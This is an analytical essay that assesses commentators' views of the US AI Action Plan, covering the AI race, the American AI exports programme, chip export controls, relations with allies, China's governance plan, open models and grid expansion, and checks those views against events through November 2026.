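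Later guidance on buying AI requires vendors to supply acceptable-use policies, user guides and a way for users to give feedback, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

Brookie's 2023 judgement has therefore held up well. Companies' duty to report to the government ended with the revocation, while the rules for the government's own use of AI remain recognisable under a new president. These rules only partly address Tiell's complaint. The current minimum practices include appeals but no right to opt out, and they apply to agencies, not to the hospitals and utilities that also worried him. They also depend on staff that agencies have had trouble finding. An agency without the people to test a high-impact system is supposed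 to stop using it, but its own Chief AI Officer can grant a waiver instead.

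## What American leadership in AI means: the race, exports and allies

Most of the Atlantic Council comments on the AI Action Plan, whose full title begins *Winning the Race*, concerned America's position in the world. The contributors used "leadership" in at least three senses: building better chips and models than anyone else, getting more countries to use American technology, and having the most influence over international rules. A country can lead in some of these senses but not others. American labs still had the most capable models in 2026, but Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were spreading faster on at least one large platform. That platform, OpenRouter, passes developers' requests to many different models. According to Lawfare, a site on national security law, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024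 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they probably overstate China's share of the whole market.

### The race argument

The case for treating AI as a race assumes that the main powers are in one contest, that the contest has a recognisable finish, and that winning it would make the United States safer. The AI Action Plan asserts that the contest exists but says little about what would count as the finish. It supports the claim about safety by arguing that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

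Ananya Kumar and Nitansha Bansal cast doubt on the first premise. They compared the plan with those of the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that all three wanted to win but understood the competition differently. The EU, for example, wanted to be first with regulatory guardrails, while the Trump administration wanted to remove regulation. There was therefore "no common scoreboard" for choosing a winner. This argument is convincing for the US and the EU but less so for the US and China, which compete for many of the same things, including foreign customers.

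Trey Herr, who directs the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, asked what the United States was racing towards. He compared AI with the naval race before the First World War, when Britain and Germany built ever bigger dreadnoughts, a type of heavily armed battleship. Both governments believed that a seagoing country's economic survival would depend on winning one large battle. Industry encouraged the competition, which drifted away from what national security required. To explain why the race was hard to stop, Herr quoted the historian William McNeill, who wrote that new ideas kept costing more than expected, but a country that paused to test them handed the technical lead to someone else. Herr concluded that without a known destination, it would be hard to tell when America had won, or whether winning was worth what it lost on the way.

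The dreadnoughts are better evidence against the third premise than against the second. Britain won the shipbuilding race. Germany had largely given up trying to match it by 1912, but war came two years later anyway. The fleets' one great battle, at Jutland in 1916, was not decisive. But Britain's larger navy blockaded Germany throughout the war, and Britain would have been much worse off if it had stopped building in 1906. McNeill's observation therefore gives supporters of the AI race a reason to continue, as well as supporting Herr's worry.

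The plan's best reply to Herr is that a race can matter without having a finish. Companies compete for market share for decades, and the leader benefits for as long as the lead lasts. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest ecosystem will win. Developers tend to write software for the chips and models that are already common, which makes those products more attractive to the next buyer. Officials can therefore measure how much of the world's AI runs on American technology. Using that measure changes the goal from having the best model to having the most users, and it doesn't show how much safety a larger share would bring or what would be worth giving up to get it.

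Kenton Thibaut had criticised a narrower version of the race argument in January 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had reportedly trained its R1 model for a fraction of the usual cost on H800 chips, which are less sophisticated than the H100s that US rules kept out of China. Some observers concluded that American export controls had failed. Thibaut thought this premature, because Chinese data centres were still running tens of thousands of chips bought before the restrictions. She expected the real effect to show in a couple of years, when those chips needed replacing. She objected to treating computing power as a "silver bullet". If having more of it wins the race, any rule that slows data centre construction looks like a threat to national security, and AI companies have a commercial interest in making that argument.

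Nearly two years later, the Lawfare article finds that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed despite the controls. This counts somewhat against Thibaut's forecast, though nobody can know what Chinese labs would have built with unlimited chips. But the finding also supports her main argument, because labs with worse access to computing power stayed close to the frontier.

### Full-stack exports and export controls

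The plan's main proposal for winning foreign users was the full-stack export package, which combines American chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security and applications. A government that lacks the expertise to assemble these parts could order them together. Trump told the Commerce Department to set up a programme for such packages in Executive Order 14320, which he signed the day the plan appeared.

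Trisha Ray called the idea novel and ambitious but thought American export controls would work against it. The headline on her comment described the plan's approach to partners as "all sticks, few carrots". Export controls let officials require a licence for advanced chips and, under the foreign direct product rule, for goods made abroad with American technology. A country that bought the whole stack would depend on permissions that Washington could refuse or withdraw.

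The programme was slow to start, and the Commerce Department did not invite proposals until April 2026. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, sets out the main conditions. In principle, at least 51 percent of the hardware's value had to be American-made, and the models had to come from majority American-owned companies. Chinese partners and Chinese open-weight models were excluded. In July the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) announced 78 applications. Officials said this was more than they had expected, while former officials told Politico that it was far fewer.

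On 16 November 2026 the department named its first 33 consortia. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead them, according to INDIA New England News' *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative* (2026). American diplomats will offer the packages abroad from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term Trump has ordered agencies to use instead of AI.) Chosen packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, open to applications from 30 November, lets companies seek help with a single deal without offering the full stack.

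Sixteen months after the plan, the programme had produced a list of approved sellers, but diplomats still had to find buyers. The programme may also get credit for business that companies would have won alone, a risk Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raised in June in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. A week after naming the consortia, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres run by American companies. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does not present the deal as part of the exports programme, so very large sales evidently don't need it.

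A rule published that same week, on 19 November, directly tested Ray's objection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials see a high risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. It also requires one for chips going to any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. GPPi had named Brazil and Indonesia as likely targets for the exports programme, so the department was promoting sales to two countries while making those sales harder.

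But the licence requirement for the five countries does not apply to chips going to American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. A Brazilian firm that wants its own chips now faces the obstacle Ray described, which gives American cloud companies in Brazil an advantage. The promise of a faster licence review is also valuable only because licences are required. Controls and exports can therefore support each other, at least where the buyer is content to rent from an American company.

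The controls did more obvious damage in June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the reaction to the one that followed Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, which he dealt with as acting commerce secretary in 2013. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official in charge of technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 AI projects of their own. Many of these projects must have begun before June, but the cutoff gave governments a good argument for continuing them.

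### Trust and trade with allies

Raul Brens thought the plan asked allies to "buy American, trust American" when it should have invited them to design AI governance together. He wrote that European and Indo-Pacific governments had built their own rules on transparency, climate and digital equity, and that American developers might now face pressure to abandon those principles. He welcomed the investment in infrastructure but thought an alliance depended more on trust than on supply chains.

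Mark Scott, of the Democracy + Tech Initiative, saw more common ground, mostly in domestic policy, where Washington and Brussels both wanted to cut red tape, fund research and retrain workers. He expected trouble over how the United States promoted its technology abroad and put its own interests first in standards bodies. The two sides were also threatening each other with tariffs at the time. Kumar and Bansal found the same international ambitions encouraging. They argued that the United States could work with other governments to keep markets open for its companies, influence how other countries adopted AI and make export controls more effective.

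These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Kumar and Bansal were pleased that an administration inclined to act alone had an international strategy, while Brens objected to its terms. Later events partly supported both views. By mid-2026 the State Department's Pax Silica initiative had brought 24 governments together on AI supply chains, and Germany and the EU joined in June, the same month as the Anthropic cutoff. In August the department added a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). This is the coordination Kumar and Bansal hoped for, but it concerns the supply of goods and gives allies little part in writing the rules for AI, which was Brens's main concern.

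The exports programme makes a small concession to allies who want technology of their own. Officials may let a foreign "national champion" be the lead supplier of hardware or models in its home country. GPPi gives the example of the French company Mistral supplying the models for a package sold in France. This probably won't satisfy many governments, because the Commerce Department decides whether to grant the exemption. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) warned that the programme's success might depend on other countries' demands for control over their AI. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* urged officials to work with allies on every layer of the stack.

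### China's plan and the standards bodies

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan has thirteen points on international cooperation. In the Atlantic Council's comparison of it with the US AI Action Plan, Graham Brookie noted that the Chinese plan was narrower, focusing on governance, standards and norms. That gives China an advantage in any comparison of diplomatic tone, because the American plan also had to cover factories, permits and power lines.

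Thibaut also wrote that the American plan treated partners mostly as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line. China, by contrast, combined sales with diplomacy. Huawei had long offered governments an "AI in a Box" product, and such offers often came with financial incentives and training that promoted Chinese ideas about governing technology. China also built coalitions of developing countries to vote with it in United Nations bodies. Thibaut was glad that Washington had recognised the appeal of an all-in-one package, but thought it was copying only the product from China's approach and leaving out the diplomacy.

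The cuts at the State Department made this worse. The plan called for countering Chinese influence in international standards bodies, and Herr found it "a cruel irony" that the office responsible had just closed in the layoffs of July 2025. Thibaut added that the department was losing people who knew these organisations well and had relationships inside them. The losses matter less in technical standards groups, where company engineers do much of the work, than in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency where governments vote and experienced diplomats are harder to replace.

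Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Democracy + Tech Initiative, described two rival views of the digital world. In his account, China treats AI as infrastructure under state control and promotes that model in UN forums, while the United States relies on markets, private enterprise and democratic alliances. He expected a fractured landscape rather than a clean split into two blocs. He also wrote that the United States was strengthening its commitment to "norms and safeguards", which fits Biden's policy better than the Action Plan. Ray had noticed an apparent jibe in the plan at the voluntary code of conduct agreed by the G7 group of rich democracies.

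Iria Puyosa, a research fellow at the same initiative, thought China's message was more attractive than the American one to countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. China presented AI as a means of development and linked it to UN goals, whereas the American aim of market dominance could look confrontational to governments already wary of dependence. But she also wrote that China's references to "secure" data flows often indicate a wish for state control, and that digital rights groups in Africa and Latin America worry about the surveillance this allows.

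Ray argued that the White House was undervaluing the power to decide what international bodies discuss and what they never take up. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and Ray suggested that an AI version of ICANN, the American-based body that coordinates internet addresses, might follow. GPPi reported in August 2026 that the Shanghai organization had been launched. The ICANN comparison may be overstated, because ICANN matters only as long as everyone on the internet must share one system of names, and AI has nothing similar for a new body to run.

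Scott looked for areas where the two rivals might still cooperate. Both had signed the Bletchley Park Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and both plans aimed to make AI widely available, improve datasets and expand energy infrastructure. He suggested sharing data on public health and biotechnology, exchanging experience in upgrading power grids, and setting common technical standards, but stressed that these were only possibilities. Neither government would necessarily gain by sharing data, particularly in biotechnology, where each may suspect military uses. Common standards seem more realistic.

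### Infrastructure, open models and the grid

Even the critics liked much of the plan's domestic programme. Brens praised its investment in infrastructure and workers. Bansal, in the comment she wrote alone, welcomed its support for open models, its steps to give more developers access to computing power, and its attention to the whole supply chain, from energy and chips to training.

Esteban Ponce de León, a fellow at the DFRLab, explained why that support is hard to reconcile with the pursuit of the best model. A better model attracts more users, whose data helps its developer build a still better one, so a few companies may come to dominate. Those companies could raise safety standards across the industry, since competitors would have to match them, but they could also train models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful. Open models instead spread influence by letting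 anyone build on them, and he warned that Chinese ones were gaining ground. He suspected that the lasting advantage would come from making other countries depend on American AI as infrastructure.

The OpenRouter figures suggest that he was right to worry about Chinese models. His last point has a further problem, because an open model creates less dependence than a closed one. A foreign government can run it on its own machines, and no American official can switch it off. After June 2026 that makes open models more attractive, but it also means that the models allies would trust most give Washington the least control.

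Joseph Webster thought both parties could support two of the plan's energy proposals, funding new kinds of batteries and expanding the electricity grid. The batteries would be useful in self-driving cars and military drones. According to his figures, the United States built only 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 925 miles a year from 2015 to 2019. He blamed low investment under Biden. One estimate put the energy provisions of Biden's Inflation Reduction Act at more than $1 trillion over a decade, but just $2.9 billion of that was direct funding for transmission.

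Large power lines often take ten years to plan and build, so the 2023 total, down 94 percent, mostly reflects earlier decisions. Mileage is also a poor test of what the plan proposes. Webster expected the plan to encourage better wires on existing routes and "dynamic line ratings", which let operators send more power through a line when the weather keeps it cool. Both would increase the supply to data centres without new routes.

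### How much of the plan was new

Brookie thought the plan continued more policy from Trump's first term and Biden's term than its rhetoric implied. He cited infrastructure, chip manufacturing, and competition with foreign adversaries in innovation and talent, and said the main change was in "governance and guardrails". Herr agreed in part, writing that the administration had essentially rebranded the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and a Biden programme on secure software.

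Brookie's claim of continuity is right about infrastructure. Trump's replacement for Biden's order on AI data centres also offered federal land, but dropped Biden's clean power requirement. There is less continuity on talent. Biden's Executive Order 14110 was meant to make it easier for foreign AI specialists to come to the United States, while the Action Plan focuses on training Americans and has no comparable programme for immigrants. Brookie's exception for governance is also slightly too broad, since the Trump administration kept much of Biden's approach to the government's own use of AI.

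The largest change that Brookie's summary leaves out is in export policy. In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, and two months later the Action Plan made selling American AI abroad a foreign policy goal. The two presidents' policies have since become slightly closer, because the November 2026 regulation that formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule also introduced licences for five of the countries that Biden's rule would have covered.
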